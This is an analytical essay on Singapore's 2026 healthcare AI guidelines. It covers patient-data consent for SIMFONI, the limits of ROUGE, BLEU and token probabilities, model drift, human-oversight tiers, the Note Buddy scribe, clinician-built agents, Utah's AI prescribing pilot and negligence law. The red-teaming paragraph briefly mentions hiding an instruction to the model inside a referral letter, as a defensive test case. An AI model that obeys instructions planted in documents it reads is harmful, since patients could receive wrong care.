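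SIMFONI adapts existing models using Singapore's clinical guidelines and patient data. The first tools will support decisions on diabetes, high blood pressure and hyperlipidaemia in primary care. Others will combine several kinds of data to help diagnose and manage cataracts, glaucoma and retinal disease. CRIS's *Singapore Medical Foundation AI Model (SIMFONI)* calls the work early-stage, and there are no performance results yet.

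The patient data come through TRUST, a national platform from 2022 that gives public researchers and selected companies access to nearly 50 anonymised datasets. On 5 August, Andre Low, an opposition Non-Constituency MP, asked in Parliament whether the government would seek patients' consent before using their data. *AI becomes a non-starter in healthcare if there is inherent distrust* (Teo, 2026) reports that Ong replied that asking for everyone's consent, even for anonymised data, would make the project "a non-starter". He said that Singapore needs AI because its population and workforce are ageing, and that there had been no leaks so far.

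There is a good statistical argument for Ong's position. People who refuse consent or never reply may differ from those who agree. If older or poorer patients drop out more often, the model will be less representative of the people who most need it. Finding and asking every patient in years of old records would also be slow, and some have died.

One argument for consent is that patients gave the information to get treatment. Removing names and identity numbers makes patients harder to recognise, but an unusual combination of age, diagnosis and dates may still identify them, and linking datasets adds more clues. Tan said in April that HEALIX, the public sector's platform for building healthcare AI, combines anonymised clinical and socioeconomic information. The health system has also had data breaches. In 2019 an opposition MP told Parliament that a cyber-attack on SingHealth and a leak from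 the HIV registry had shaken public confidence, according to the Workers' Party's *Ministry of Health Committee of Supply 2019 cuts* (2019).

Opposition MPs had raised a related issue before Parliament enacted the Health Information Act in February 2026. *Speech by Fadli Fawzi on the Health Information Bill* explained that patients can block access to their national health record but can't stop providers from adding to it. *Speech by Louis Chua on the Health Information Bill* asked the government to consider a full opt-out for patients who understand the risks. That debate was about records that doctors share, not AI training, but an opt-out would also be a compromise for SIMFONI.

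It is hard to predict how many people would use an opt-out. In a 2018 survey cited by the Workers' Party, just over 11% of respondents preferred to leave the national record altogether, and 56% wanted providers to ask for explicit consent before opening their records, except in emergencies. Ong said in July 2025 that very few patients in other countries restrict sharing. If he is right, SIMFONI would lose little data to an opt-out.

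Low had also asked whether assessors independent of the developers would test if the models can memorise or reproduce identifiable patient information, and whether the Ministry of Health (MOH) would publish the standards and findings. The argument about consent doesn't answer these questions. In its reply, *Testing and Safeguards for Singapore Medical Foundation AI Model (SIMFONI) Initiative* (2026), MOH promises "rigorous testing" by an independent Safety and Evaluation unit before deployment, but doesn't mention memorisation or publication. Testing for memorisation wouldn't require patients' consent or exclude anyone's data, and publishing the results would give the public a better reason for trust than the absence of leaks so far.

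When a public hospital uses an outside company's model, the company must also give a legally binding commitment not to store the model's inputs or outputs, according to the Ministry of Health's *Data Security Requirements Apply to AI Tools That Process Patient Data* (2026).

### Testing generative AI

Sensitivity and AUC work for tools that give a score or a yes-or-no answer, but a generative model writes text, and there are many correct ways to write a case note. Developers have often used automatic scores that compare the model's text with a reference written by a person. ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the model's text, while BLEU measures how many of the model's words and short phrases appear in the reference. AIHGle 2.0 warns that such scores can miss clinical errors.

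Suppose the reference is "The patient is allergic to penicillin and takes warfarin daily". The table shows the scores of two possible summaries. Here, ROUGE compares single words and BLEU compares phrases of up to four words.

| Model's summary | ROUGE recall | BLEU | Clinically correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patient is not allergic to penicillin and takes warfarin daily | 100% | 0.70 | No |
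| He takes warfarin every day and has a penicillin allergy | 40% | 0 | Yes |

The first summary could kill the patient, but it contains every word of the reference. Its added "not" lowers its BLEU score from a perfect 1 to 0.70, the same drop a harmless extra word in that place would cause. The second summary is safe but scores lower because it uses different words. A developer who chose the model with the better scores would choose the dangerous one. Clinicians therefore need to read a sample of outputs and count omissions, invented details and reversed meanings, giving more weight to errors that could cause harm.

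The guidelines also cover retrieval, in which the system searches a set of approved documents and gives the relevant passages to the model along with the question. This can keep answers up to date and lets a doctor check the source. However, the search may return an outdated document, or the model may misread the right one. Developers should test the search and the model's answers separately, because a better model won't fix a search that returns the wrong documents.

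In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail. When testing a clinical assistant, they might swap two drugs with similar names, ask for a child's dose without giving a weight, or hide an instruction to the model in a referral letter. Ordinary test cases seldom include these. Red teaming can find dangerous failures, but it can't measure how often they will occur in practice, because the testers chose the cases.

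If an AI system can take actions, developers need to test those actions as well as its output. Tan said in August that developers and hospitals must move from "assuring outputs to assuring actions", which includes being able to reconstruct what a system did. For example, tests should detect when a system opens the wrong patient's record, even if its final note is correct.

### Token probabilities as a measure of certainty

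AIHGle 2.0 presents token probabilities as a fairly promising way to estimate a model's certainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate token a probability, so a developer can set the system to mark passages where the probabilities are low.

Suppose a model drafts an instruction in five tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.60, 0.99 and 0.97, where the third is the dose. Multiplying them gives 0.54 for the whole instruction. A long note would score close to zero on this measure even if every line were right, so developers often use an average instead. Here the geometric mean is 0.88, which looks reassuring even though the dose has a probability of only 0.60. Checking the tokens that matter clinically, such as drug names, doses and the word "not", is more useful.

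A model can also seem unsure of an answer because it splits the probability among different wordings. For example, it might give "twice daily" a probability of 45%, "every 12 hours" 40% and "once daily" 15%. No phrase reaches 50%, but the first two describe the same dosing schedule, which has a combined probability of 85%. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

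A token probability estimates how likely the text is, not whether it is true. If a transcription program gets a drug's name wrong, it may still assign high probabilities to the rest of the sentence. Later training can also distort the probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before it was trained to be an assistant, and less closely afterwards.

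More recent evidence gives the guidelines some support. Bentegeac and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested nine models on about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.87. The models' stated confidence did considerably worse, so developers who have access to token probabilities should prefer them.

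Even at 0.87, a wrong answer would outrank a right one in about one comparison in eight. The questions were also multiple-choice, where a single token gives the answer. A case note has hundreds of tokens and can be wrong because it omits something, such as an allergy, which leaves no token to check. Models that reason at length present a further difficulty because their answer, right or wrong, may be determined before they write it down. Token probabilities can help decide which notes a doctor reads first, but a high score doesn't justify leaving a note unread.

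### Model drift and updates

Model drift can occur when a hospital buys new scanners or doctors start to prescribe a new drug. In New Zealand, an equation developed using data from people with diabetes who were recruited before screening became widespread later overestimated women's median cardiovascular risk roughly threefold. A similar change could affect ACE-AI soon after its launch, because Ong expects all three public healthcare clusters to share one medical record system by 2028. If the new system records diagnoses or test results differently, the model will receive different inputs for the same patients.

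ACE-AI will also affect the outcome it predicts. Doctors will screen high-risk patients three times as often, so they will find more disease among them, and the tool may look more accurate than it is. But if early advice works, some of these patients will never develop diabetes and will count as false alarms. Developers can't separate the two effects by checking predictions against later diagnoses. Introducing the tool in some clinics before others, ideally in random order, would give them a comparison group.

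The same problem is worse for a continuously learning model, which keeps adjusting to new data while in use. Such a model can adapt to a new scanner without an update from its developer. But it can also learn from its own effects on care or from a batch of bad data, and after a few months it is no longer the model that the developer tested. It is safer to let the model learn in the background and release each new version only after it passes a test on data never used for training.

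Companies used to have to notify HSA before changing a registered device, which made frequent releases awkward. Under the Change Management Program in GL-04, a company can get HSA's approval in advance for the changes it plans to make, which can include bug fixes, new features and improvements to the algorithm. It can then release each change under its own quality system, without a separate notification or fee, while HSA monitors the device on the market.

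For example, the maker of a fracture detector might plan to retrain it each year on recent X-rays. The maker could promise to keep the detector's purpose and inputs the same, and to release each new version only if sensitivity stays above a fixed level in every age group. Training the detector to find tumours as well would change its intended purpose and should need a new review.

The program suits software better than a separate review of every small correction, which can leave patients exposed to a known fault until the review is finished. But HSA may see a bad update only after it has reached hospitals, so patient safety depends heavily on how precisely the company describes the changes and the tests they must pass. "Improve performance" would be too vague to approve, because a new version can improve on average while getting worse for one group of patients. A model that adjusts itself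 after every patient is harder to fit into the program, because its developer can't list the changes in advance and can at best propose limits on them.

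## How healthcare organisations should assess risk and supervise AI

In AIHGle 2.0, MOH and HSA ask each deployer to assess the risk of an AI tool for itself. Even thorough testing by the developer may not show how dangerous the tool will be in a particular hospital, because that also depends on which patients the staff use it for, how much time they have to check its output, and what happens after a mistake.

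### Harm, probability and human oversight

The deployer considers how badly an error could hurt a patient and how likely that harm is. A program that drafts letters to patients might get a detail wrong in one letter out of ten without injuring anyone. A program that suggests blood thinner doses might suggest a wrong dose for only one patient in 2,000, but that patient could die.

The probability of harm depends on the staff as well as the software. For example, a hospital might produce 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year, of which 1,000 omit something important. If doctors correct 90% of these, 100 bad notes enter the records, and if one in 50 of those leads to an injury, the hospital injures two patients a year. If the doctors become less careful and correct only half of the bad notes, 500 enter the records and injuries rise to ten a year with the same software. The share of errors that staff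 correct is the figure a hospital is least likely to know, since people who trust a tool may check it less closely.

The guidelines then cross the two kinds of use with three levels of human oversight. This gives six cases.

| Oversight | Clinical | Clinical-Ops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-in-the-loop: a person makes each decision | Software marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray, and a doctor decides what they are | A program drafts a case note, and the doctor checks it before filing it |
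| Human-over-the-loop: a person supervises and can take over | A program ranks patients' vital signs by urgency, and a nurse watches the list | A chatbot teaches patients about their medicines, and pharmacists supervise it |
| Human-out-of-the-loop: no person is involved when the AI acts | A program changes a patient's dose by itself | A machine dispenses medicines by itself |

The vital-signs and dose-changing examples were added for illustration, while the other four draw on examples in the guidelines. MOH and HSA advise against the deployments in the bottom row, which conflict with their statement that human oversight is mandatory.

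The two pharmacy examples fall on either side of the limit. Pharmacists may let a chatbot explain how to take a medicine, because the information is standardised and they can step in if a conversation goes wrong. But a machine that dispenses without supervision can hand over the wrong tablets, and the patient may swallow them before anyone notices. Dispensing can count as Clinical-Ops because the machine only fills a prescription a doctor has already written.

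A patient's question can also move the chatbot's use into a different cell. If a patient says she feels dizzy and asks whether to skip tonight's tablet, any specific answer is advice on treatment, which is a Clinical use. The chatbot should pass that question to a pharmacist. A pharmacist supervising 40 conversations at once may not be able to answer in time, so a hospital needs to decide how many conversations one person can properly supervise.

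Of the four cases with some oversight, the vital-signs case is the most delicate. A nurse watching a ranked list will naturally look at the top, so she is least likely to catch the most serious error, a very sick patient wrongly ranked near the bottom.

### What the organisation has to set up

AIHGle 2.0 recommends three separate groups. A governance body decides which tools to deploy and what risk to accept, an operating unit runs them, and an audit unit checks the work. The groups are separate because people who chose a tool, or who run it every day, have some interest in believing it works.

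The organisation should also keep a registry of its AI tools, because a hospital can't respond to a fault in a model if it doesn't know which departments use it. A useful entry would give the tool's purpose, its version, the person responsible and the level of oversight. The registry also has to include AI features added by updates to software the hospital already owns, because staff may not think of them as new tools.

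Before deployment, the tool should perform at least as well as current practice, so the hospital has to measure both. Doctors' notes contain omissions, so a fair test counts omissions in their notes as well as in the AI's. The hospital must also decide which measure matters, because a tool can save time and still leave out more allergies than a doctor would.

A pilot then shows whether the tool works with the hospital's own staff and equipment. The hospital has to keep monitoring the tool after the pilot, partly because of model drift. It should also be able to shut the tool down, so it needs to decide in advance who may do so and on what evidence, and make sure staff still know how to work without it.

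Incidents can fall to three regulators: HSA, MOH and the Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces Singapore's main privacy law. One failure can involve all three. For example, if a diagnostic program attaches one patient's results to another patient's record, the error is a device fault, a danger to patient care and possibly a data breach.

### Note Buddy as a worked example

SingHealth, the largest public healthcare cluster, introduced Note Buddy in August 2024. The program transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft the doctor's note. It is a good test of the guidelines because it is ordinary and widely used.

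Note Buddy, an AI note-taking tool, is a Clinical-Ops tool. In August 2026, the opposition MP Jamus Lim asked whether AI note-taking tools were medical devices and, if not, what mandatory safeguards applied. The Ministry of Health's reply, *AI-Assisted Clinical Note-Taking Tools* (2026), confirmed that they are not medical devices and named one safeguard, that healthcare professionals must review the notes before adding them to their records. This review requirement puts Note Buddy in the human-in-the-loop row.

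The most detailed evidence comes from *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, in which Tan, Rafi and colleagues studied Note Buddy at Singapore General Hospital between December 2024 and May 2025. The version they studied used OpenAI's GPT-4o and usually took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a draft. The doctor then reviewed the draft, edited it if necessary and manually copied it into the patient's record.

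Copying Note Buddy's text into the record system was a nuisance, but it probably made the tool safer because it gave doctors at least one chance to look at the text. Connecting the two systems directly would save time but remove that chance, so the hospital should treat the connection as a change in risk.

In the risk assessment, the worst plausible harm is serious, because another doctor could later rely on a note that omits an allergy or gives the wrong dose. The probability is harder to estimate. According to Singapore General Hospital's *Focusing on patient interaction* (2026), Note Buddy had produced more than 67,000 medical and administrative notes for over 5,000 staff by December 2025. If one note in 1,000 contained a serious error that nobody corrected, there would be about 67 such notes. Total use averages only about 13 notes per person over 16 months, so many users have probably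 just tried the tool.

SingHealth (2024) announced that its Division of Digital Strategy had developed Note Buddy and that the tool runs on Tandem, Synapxe's secure platform for generative AI. Tandem uses Microsoft's service for OpenAI models. SingHealth therefore both develops and deploys the tool, so a separate audit unit matters more than it would for a purchased product. Two of the time study's ten authors work in the SingHealth office that the paper credits with developing the software, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some institutional bias is possible.

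A single registry entry for "Note Buddy" would hide a good deal of variation, because clinicians can write their own prompts, which set the structure and terminology of the note. All nine clinicians in the study used prompts they had set up themselves. With a prompt for a very short note, Note Buddy may leave out details that it would include with another prompt. SingHealth can't audit every prompt by hand, but it could register and test the ones in its shared library.

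The performance test gives a mixed answer. Five observers sat in on 169 consultations, 78 with Note Buddy and 91 without it.

| Measure | Without Note Buddy | With Note Buddy | Clear difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent at the computer per patient | 5.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes | Yes, but only just |
| Share of the consultation spent looking at the patient | 69.6% | 77.1% | Yes |
| Total time per patient | 13.7 minutes | 13.2 minutes | No |

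Note Buddy seems to let doctors give patients more attention, but not see more patients. The time saving could be from three seconds to a minute and a half. The average doctor may gain less than the nine clinicians, who were experienced users and chose which of their sessions to run with the tool.

The study leaves the main safety question open. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the notes were accurate, though they cite an earlier pilot in the hospital's urology clinic that found them comparable to clinicians' own. They also did not separate the time doctors spent checking the draft from the rest of their time at the computer, so the study cannot show whether some of the 0.8 minutes saved came from reading less carefully. This matters because MOH relies on this check as the safeguard.

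Language is another gap in the evidence. Note Buddy handles English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese, but 63 of the 78 consultations were in English, 14 in Mandarin, one in Malay and none in Tamil or Cantonese. SingHealth would need separate evidence before concluding that Note Buddy performs as well as current practice for patients who speak Tamil.

SingHealth ran a pilot, but not in the order that the 2026 guidelines (AIHGle 2.0) later recommended. In September 2024 it planned to give Note Buddy to all its clinicians by the end of the year, but the time study began only on 27 December. A hospital starting now should do the comparison before rolling out a tool, because it is harder to withdraw once thousands of people are used to it.

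To monitor AI-drafted notes, it is better to have another clinician compare a sample of final notes with what people said in the room than to rely on how often doctors change the drafts. That rate is hard to interpret alone, because a doctor who leaves a draft unchanged may have found it correct or may not have read it properly. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service on the Gold Coast in which doctors accepted 58% of AI-drafted notes without modification, although there was some evidence of invented or incorrect content.

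Note Buddy does not store audio recordings, which protects patients' privacy but makes incidents harder to investigate. If a patient insists that she mentioned an allergy and the note omits it, there is no recording to check. Any transcript the hospital kept could also be wrong, because the software may have misheard her. SingHealth could record a small number of consultations, with the patients' agreement, only to test the notes.

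Note Buddy would be fairly easy to shut down, because doctors can go back to typing. A wrong note would not normally be a medical device incident to report to HSA, so a healthcare organisation would report harm to patients to MOH and data leaks to the Personal Data Protection Commission.

Organisations also have to repeat the assessment as the tool's uses grow. Staff now use Note Buddy to turn existing records into referral letters and discharge summaries. A doctor who has just finished a ten-minute consultation can notice from memory that the note omits something, but this is harder with a summary of a three-week hospital stay, much of which other people handled. SingHealth also plans a real-time translator for languages such as Tagalog and Burmese. A mistranslated answer could mislead the doctor during the consultation, before there is a note to review.

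Note Buddy may not be kept. In *AI Innovation Balanced with Coordination to Maximise Healthcare Impact*, MOH's chief information officer, Colin Lim, wrote in March 2026 that MOH and the clusters would soon choose a single documentation tool for all of them. One tool would be easier to audit than three, but an error in it would reach every public hospital. If they choose a tool other than Note Buddy, most of the evidence above will have to be collected again.

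### Whether a small clinic could do this

Private clinics already use the same kind of tool. Tech Edition (2025) reported that 25 clinics in Singapore had adopted an AI scribe from Medow. AIHGle 2.0 comes with a short toolkit meant to help organisations new to deploying AI carry out their main duties.

A clinic with two doctors and a receptionist can easily do some of this. It can list its AI tools on one page, name the doctor responsible for each, check every note an AI scribe writes for the first few weeks, and keep contact details for the vendor and the regulators at the front desk. It can also stop using the scribe the same day if something goes wrong.

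A clinic with only one doctor can't set up three separate groups, since the same doctor would choose the AI tool, use it and audit it. The clinic also sees too few patients to find rare errors. Suppose 2% of an AI scribe's notes contain a serious mistake. A doctor who carefully checks 50 notes still has a 36% chance of finding none (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times), and might reasonably conclude that the tool is safe. If 25 clinics each checked 50 notes and pooled the results, they would expect to find about 25 mistakes.

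MOH could organise that pooling, or let clinics rely on a hospital cluster's audit of the same product. A standard AI audit would help a small clinic more than another checklist. MOH is already doing something similar for cybersecurity. In *Health Providers Will Be Supported Through Cybersecurity Transition*, Colin Lim wrote that MOH was working with consultants on standard security packages for healthcare providers, with transparent prices.

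There is little information on how much such duties burden small practices. When an MP asked in March 2026 whether regulatory burdens were driving independent clinics into corporate chains, the Ministry of Health (MOH) replied that it does not monitor such consolidation (*Consolidation of small medical practices by corporate chains*, 2026). AIHGle 2.0 is only advice, so small clinics are more likely to skip the parts they can't do. That seems tolerable for a scribe, but a clinic that can't get an outside audit should use a Clinical tool only if a doctor checks every result.

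### AI that may raise an alert but never lower it

At the MOH Office for Healthcare Transformation (MOHT), AI that assesses alerts about patients may raise an alert's severity but never lower it. If a fixed rule marks a blood-pressure reading as urgent, the reading stays urgent even if the AI classifies it as harmless.

This suits the kind of care MOHT develops. MOHT's *Primary Tech-Enhanced Care (PTEC) Home Monitoring Programme* describes a scheme in which patients measure their vital signs at home and submit them through an app, which gives immediate feedback and shares the readings with their polyclinic team. Because the patients are at home, nobody is nearby to notice if one looks very ill when the system has ranked their reading as routine.

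The drawback is false alarms. The table uses invented figures to compare three arrangements for 10,000 readings, 200 of them from patients who are getting worse. The fixed rule catches 80% of these patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other readings. The AI catches 90% and raises a false alarm for 5%. The last row assumes that the fixed rule's errors and the AI's errors are unrelated.

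| Arrangement | Worsening patients caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule alone | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| AI alone | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Fixed rule, with AI allowed only to raise alerts | 196 | 1,421 | 12% |

MOHT's approach catches 36 more patients than the fixed rule alone but adds 441 false alarms, or about 12 for each extra patient. That is probably worthwhile if a nurse can deal with a false alarm in five minutes. It catches only 16 more patients than letting the AI decide alone and adds 931 false alarms, or 58 for each extra patient. In practice the fixed rule and the AI will often make the same mistakes, which reduces both the number of extra patients caught and the number of extra false alarms. But however good the AI becomes, there will still be at least the 980 false alarms that the fixed rule produces.

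The best reason for the rule is that wrongly lowered alerts are harder to notice than wrongly raised ones. A nurse who responds to a wrongly raised alert checks the patient and finds the error, but nobody checks after the AI wrongly lowers an alert, so the hospital may learn of the error only when the patient arrives in an ambulance. The rule is also easy to test, since any lowered alert is a fault.

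However, nurses have limited time, and if only 12% of alarms are correct, they may start responding more slowly to all of them. MOHT could first have the AI record which alerts it would have lowered, without changing them. After several thousand alerts, MOHT could check how many of the patients with those lowered ratings had become worse. If almost none had, it could let the AI propose a lower severity for a nurse to confirm.

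### AI agents

The oversight table is based on the assumption that a tool does one thing. An AI agent takes a series of actions to reach a goal, and each action may belong in a different cell.

Public healthcare staff in Singapore can now build their own AI agents on AgentSea, a platform Synapxe developed with Amazon Web Services (Synapxe, *Singapore Empowers Public Healthcare Professionals with Sector-Wide Agentic AI Platform*). By 24 August 2026, about two to three months after it became available, staff had created over 12,000 agents and shared more than 300 of them for others to reuse. According to GovInsider's *Singapore’s public healthcare workers can now build their own AI agents*, the user describes the task in ordinary language and supplies any documents, the platform proposes an agent with suggested tools, and the user can test the agent on sample outputs.

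Most published examples of agents are modest. Synapxe's *AgentSea* describes a laboratory scientist's agent that fills in daily staff rosters, an Ops use that falls outside the guidelines. Kenneth Chew, a cardiologist, built an agent that consolidates patients' histories before he sees them, and says he still verifies the output and makes his own clinical assessment. More ambitious agents are being explored, including one that would help a clinical team summarise surgical rounds and do medication calculations.

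Chew's agent shows how a person can review an AI's result without supervising the steps that produced it. He reads the summary after the agent has selected which parts of the record to include. To find out what it left out, he would have to read the record himself, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Testing the agent beforehand on records he knows well is a reasonable compromise.

Errors also accumulate across steps. If an agent carries out five steps and gets each right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly about 90% of the time. A hospital that assessed each step separately might therefore approve a tool that gets the task wrong for about one patient in ten.

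In his August speech, Tan described a possible future AI agent for an elderly patient who has just left hospital. The table shows one way to classify the tasks the agent would do.

| Step | Kind of use | Suitable oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check that the patient has appointments | Clinical-Ops | Staff supervise |
| Remind the patient about medicines and follow-up | Clinical-Ops | Staff supervise |
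| Gather information for the care team | Clinical-Ops | A clinician checks it before relying on it |
| Flag a missed test | Clinical-Ops | Staff supervise |
| Detect signs that the patient is getting worse | Clinical | A clinician decides what to do |

The oversight table still works here if the hospital applies it to each step rather than giving the whole agent one label. Treating the whole agent as Clinical-Ops would put too little oversight on the last step, while requiring a clinician to approve every reminder would make the agent pointless. The hospital also needs a rule for steps it didn't foresee, and the safest is for the agent to stop and ask.

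A registry is harder to adapt. Spending half an hour auditing each of AgentSea's 12,000 agents would take 6,000 hours, or about three years for one full-time employee, and staff would build thousands more in that time. It would be more realistic to review only the agents that staff share or that handle patient records. Shared agents deserve attention because a doctor who borrows a colleague's agent doesn't know its weak points as well as its creator does. The creator has also become a developer under the guidelines, probably without realising it.

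Controls on the platform can do much of what individual review can't. Synapxe limits agents to approved tools and connectors, which are links to other systems, and keeps audit logs. An agent with no link to the prescribing system can't prescribe, whatever its instructions are. AgentSea can also detect and keep out identification numbers and financial details. These protections mainly cover privacy and access, and don't stop an agent from miscalculating a child's dose. An agent that calculates medication doses would be a Clinical tool and might well be a medical device, so Synapxe should settle with HSA whether it is a device before anyone relies on the agent.

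Two weeks after the guidelines came out, HSA's chief executive, Raymond Chua, wrote in *Shaping the Future of Healthcare Through Global Regulatory Innovation* that agents may adjust treatment independently and make decisions "beyond their original programming". He raised the more basic question of whether regulators should treat them as products with fixed capabilities or as evolving services that need continuing oversight. An agent that adjusts treatment without a person belongs in the bottom row of the table, so Chua was already considering how to regulate something that HSA advises against deploying.

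Singapore has laws for both of Chua's options. HSA could register an agent as a product with a stated purpose and a fixed set of tools, while MOH could make the hospital responsible for supervising the agent as part of a licensed service. Chua, who holds posts at both HSA and MOH, is well placed to combine the two approaches. For now, product registration seems the better way to limit what an agent can do, while supervision by the hospital seems more likely to catch an agent doing its permitted tasks badly.

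### Singapore and Utah

On 5 October 2026, the US state of Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, a practice MOH and HSA advise against. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications.

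Oversight of the acne pilot loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, which in Singapore's terms keeps a human in the loop. For the next 400, a physician reviews prescriptions after they are issued. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample, so most patients receive a prescription that no doctor has seen.

The argument for Utah's approach is that acne is common and seldom dangerous, and a short list of treatments is easy to specify. A doctor who approves hundreds of routine prescriptions and changes almost none of them adds delay and cost but little safety. The pilot also produces evidence on what happens when the doctor is less involved, which Singapore can't get from tools that always have a person in the loop.

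These patient counts are too small to rule out rare errors, however. If reviewers find no serious errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, for example, and a mistake of that kind could matter a great deal yet be too rare to show up in the first 500 cases. It would be better to tie each reduction in supervision to a measured error rate than to a count of patients.

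Singapore's approach has the advantage of simplicity. A hospital doesn't have to judge whether a tool is reliable enough to work unsupervised, and a professional is always responsible for the patient at the time. This is a sensible default for advice that covers every hospital and clinic in the country, whereas Utah has approved one company for one condition. An AI prescriber can also repeat a mistake across thousands of patients before a weekly sample reveals it.

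But the ban on the bottom row doesn't follow from the guidelines' own risk method. If risk is the combination of harm and probability, letting AI prescribe an acne cream from a short list is less risky than many Clinical tools that MOH and HSA accept with a doctor in the loop. In Singapore, a tool can't move down the table however well it performs. MOH and HSA could keep the ban for dispensing and most prescribing, but allow oversight of a few low-harm uses to be loosened in stages, with the maximum error rate for each stage set in advance.

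## What clinicians remain responsible for and what patients are told

MOH and HSA call human oversight mandatory, but this oversight depends on a professional who can tell when the AI is wrong. Under AIHGle 2.0, using AI does not change that professional's responsibility for the patient. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug on a program's advice is still responsible for the error. Ng (2026), a urologist who was then president of the Singapore Medical Association, likewise wrote in the month the guidelines came out that responsibility "still rests with the individual clinician, not the AI".

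### Duties when using a tool

MOH and HSA expect professionals to check what goes into an AI tool. Scott Wong, a doctor who built a program to read photographs of home COVID-19 tests, gives an example in the Singapore Medical Association's magazine. Some patients photographed the test kit lying on its instruction sheet, which had a drawing of a positive result. Software could read the drawing instead of the kit, and a nurse who saw only the software's answer would have no reason to doubt it.

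Professionals must also verify the output, and the work this takes varies widely. A doctor needs only a few seconds to confirm a fracture that the software has marked on an X-ray, but has to read the whole image to confirm that the software was right to mark nothing.

Users should recognise when a tool has failed. This is easy when a screen freezes, but harder when an alarm for blood infections stays silent because laboratory results have stopped arriving, since the alarm is also silent when it detects no infection.

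Finally, professionals should keep the skills to work without AI. They need those skills when the system is down and when they check its output, since a doctor who can no longer read an X-ray unaided can't judge whether the software's reading is correct.

A professional can't carry out these duties alone. The hospital chooses the tool and decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and the developer knows far more about the training data than any user.

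### Diagnosis, advice and professional discipline

Singapore law treats a doctor's diagnosis differently from the advice that follows it. Section 37 of the Civil Law Act, in force since 1 July 2022, sets the standard of care for medical advice. Diagnosis and treatment remain under the common law, which judges develop case by case, according to the explanatory statement to the Parliament of Singapore's *Civil Law (Amendment) Bill* (2020).

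For diagnosis and treatment, the courts apply the Bolam-Bolitho test, named after two English cases. A doctor is not negligent if a respectable body of doctors would accept what he did and their opinion is logical. Section 37 starts from a similar test but adds conditions. The doctors' opinion must require the patient to receive two kinds of information:

- what a reasonable person in the patient's circumstances would need to make an informed decision
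- what the doctor knows, or ought to know, is important to this particular patient.

A doctor may withhold such information only with reasonable justification. Fear that it would discourage the patient from having a beneficial procedure is not enough by itself.

If software misses a tumour on a scan and the doctor agrees with it, the common law governs the mistake. Section 37 applies if the doctor passes on the software's 2% estimate of an operation's risk without saying that the figure is unreliable for patients over 80. One tool can raise both issues in the same consultation.

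Under section 37, an opinion is logical if the doctors who hold it have weighed the risks and benefits, and if it is consistent and does not contradict proven facts. If a hospital's own audit showed that an AI tool missed half of all fractures in children, for example, doctors could hardly defend relying on it for children by showing that many of their colleagues did the same.

The Singapore Medical Council can also discipline doctors under its ethical code, whose current edition took effect in 2017. The Singapore Medical Association (2016) explained that doctors have to follow the code's "you must" statements unless circumstances prevent them. The code predates generative AI, so its general rules on competent care, accurate records and consent have to cover the new tools.

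A single ordinary mistake is not enough for a doctor to be disciplined. *A healthcare professional's duty to advise*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, describes the case of Lim Lian Arn, a doctor whom a tribunal fined S$100,000 for not explaining the risks of a simple steroid injection. A higher court overturned the conviction, partly because the doctor's failing was a one-off in a routine procedure. By analogy, a doctor would probably not be disciplined for missing one error in an AI-drafted note, but might be for signing every draft unread.

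### Following or overriding the AI

Singapore's courts do not appear to have ruled on a doctor's reliance on AI. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, a court would probably ask whether the hospital had tested the tool on similar patients, whether the doctor made his own assessment, and whether anything in the record should have made him suspicious. It might also expect more of some doctors than others. In an earlier case about a delayed lung cancer diagnosis, the Court of Appeal accepted that emergency doctors work under pressure and can't review a case as thoroughly as a specialist in a clinic.

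Overriding the AI carries a different risk. Nobody is hurt if the doctor's own choice is right, but after a mistake the hospital's computer may hold a record that the doctor rejected the AI's recommendation, whether or not that recommendation was correct.

A partial precedent is *Ang Yong Guan v SMC*, which the lawyer Kuah Boon Theng discussed at a seminar covered by the Singapore Medical Association (2026). The court held that a doctor who departs from standard guidelines needs an objective justification, clearly documented in the notes. An AI recommendation is not a standard guideline, because no professional body has endorsed it for that patient. Even so, a cautious doctor may conclude that they need to write an explanation only when they disagree with the AI.

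That gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI when they are unsure, which is when their independent judgement is most useful. A hospital could reduce the imbalance by asking doctors for a one-line reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI, at least for serious decisions. MOH could also state that an AI's output does not by itself set the standard of care.

The standard may shift. SMU City Perspectives' *Untangling the legal web* leaves open whether the meaning of medical negligence will have to change. Lee (2026), who succeeded Ng as the Association's president, warned in *Physician Leadership* that institutions slow to adopt validated AI could fall measurably behind in diagnostic accuracy. If he is right, patients may one day sue doctors for not using AI.

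It is also unclear who would compensate a patient injured by an AI error. *Medical AI, standard of care in negligence and tort law* argues that negligence law is flexible enough to deal with AI because it depends on fault. Existing doctrines that make a hospital liable for others' wrongs do not by themselves make it liable when nobody was at fault. This is reasonable for hospitals, but if a careful developer's well-tested tool makes a rare error and a careful doctor reasonably accepts it, the injured patient may be unable to win a negligence claim against anyone.

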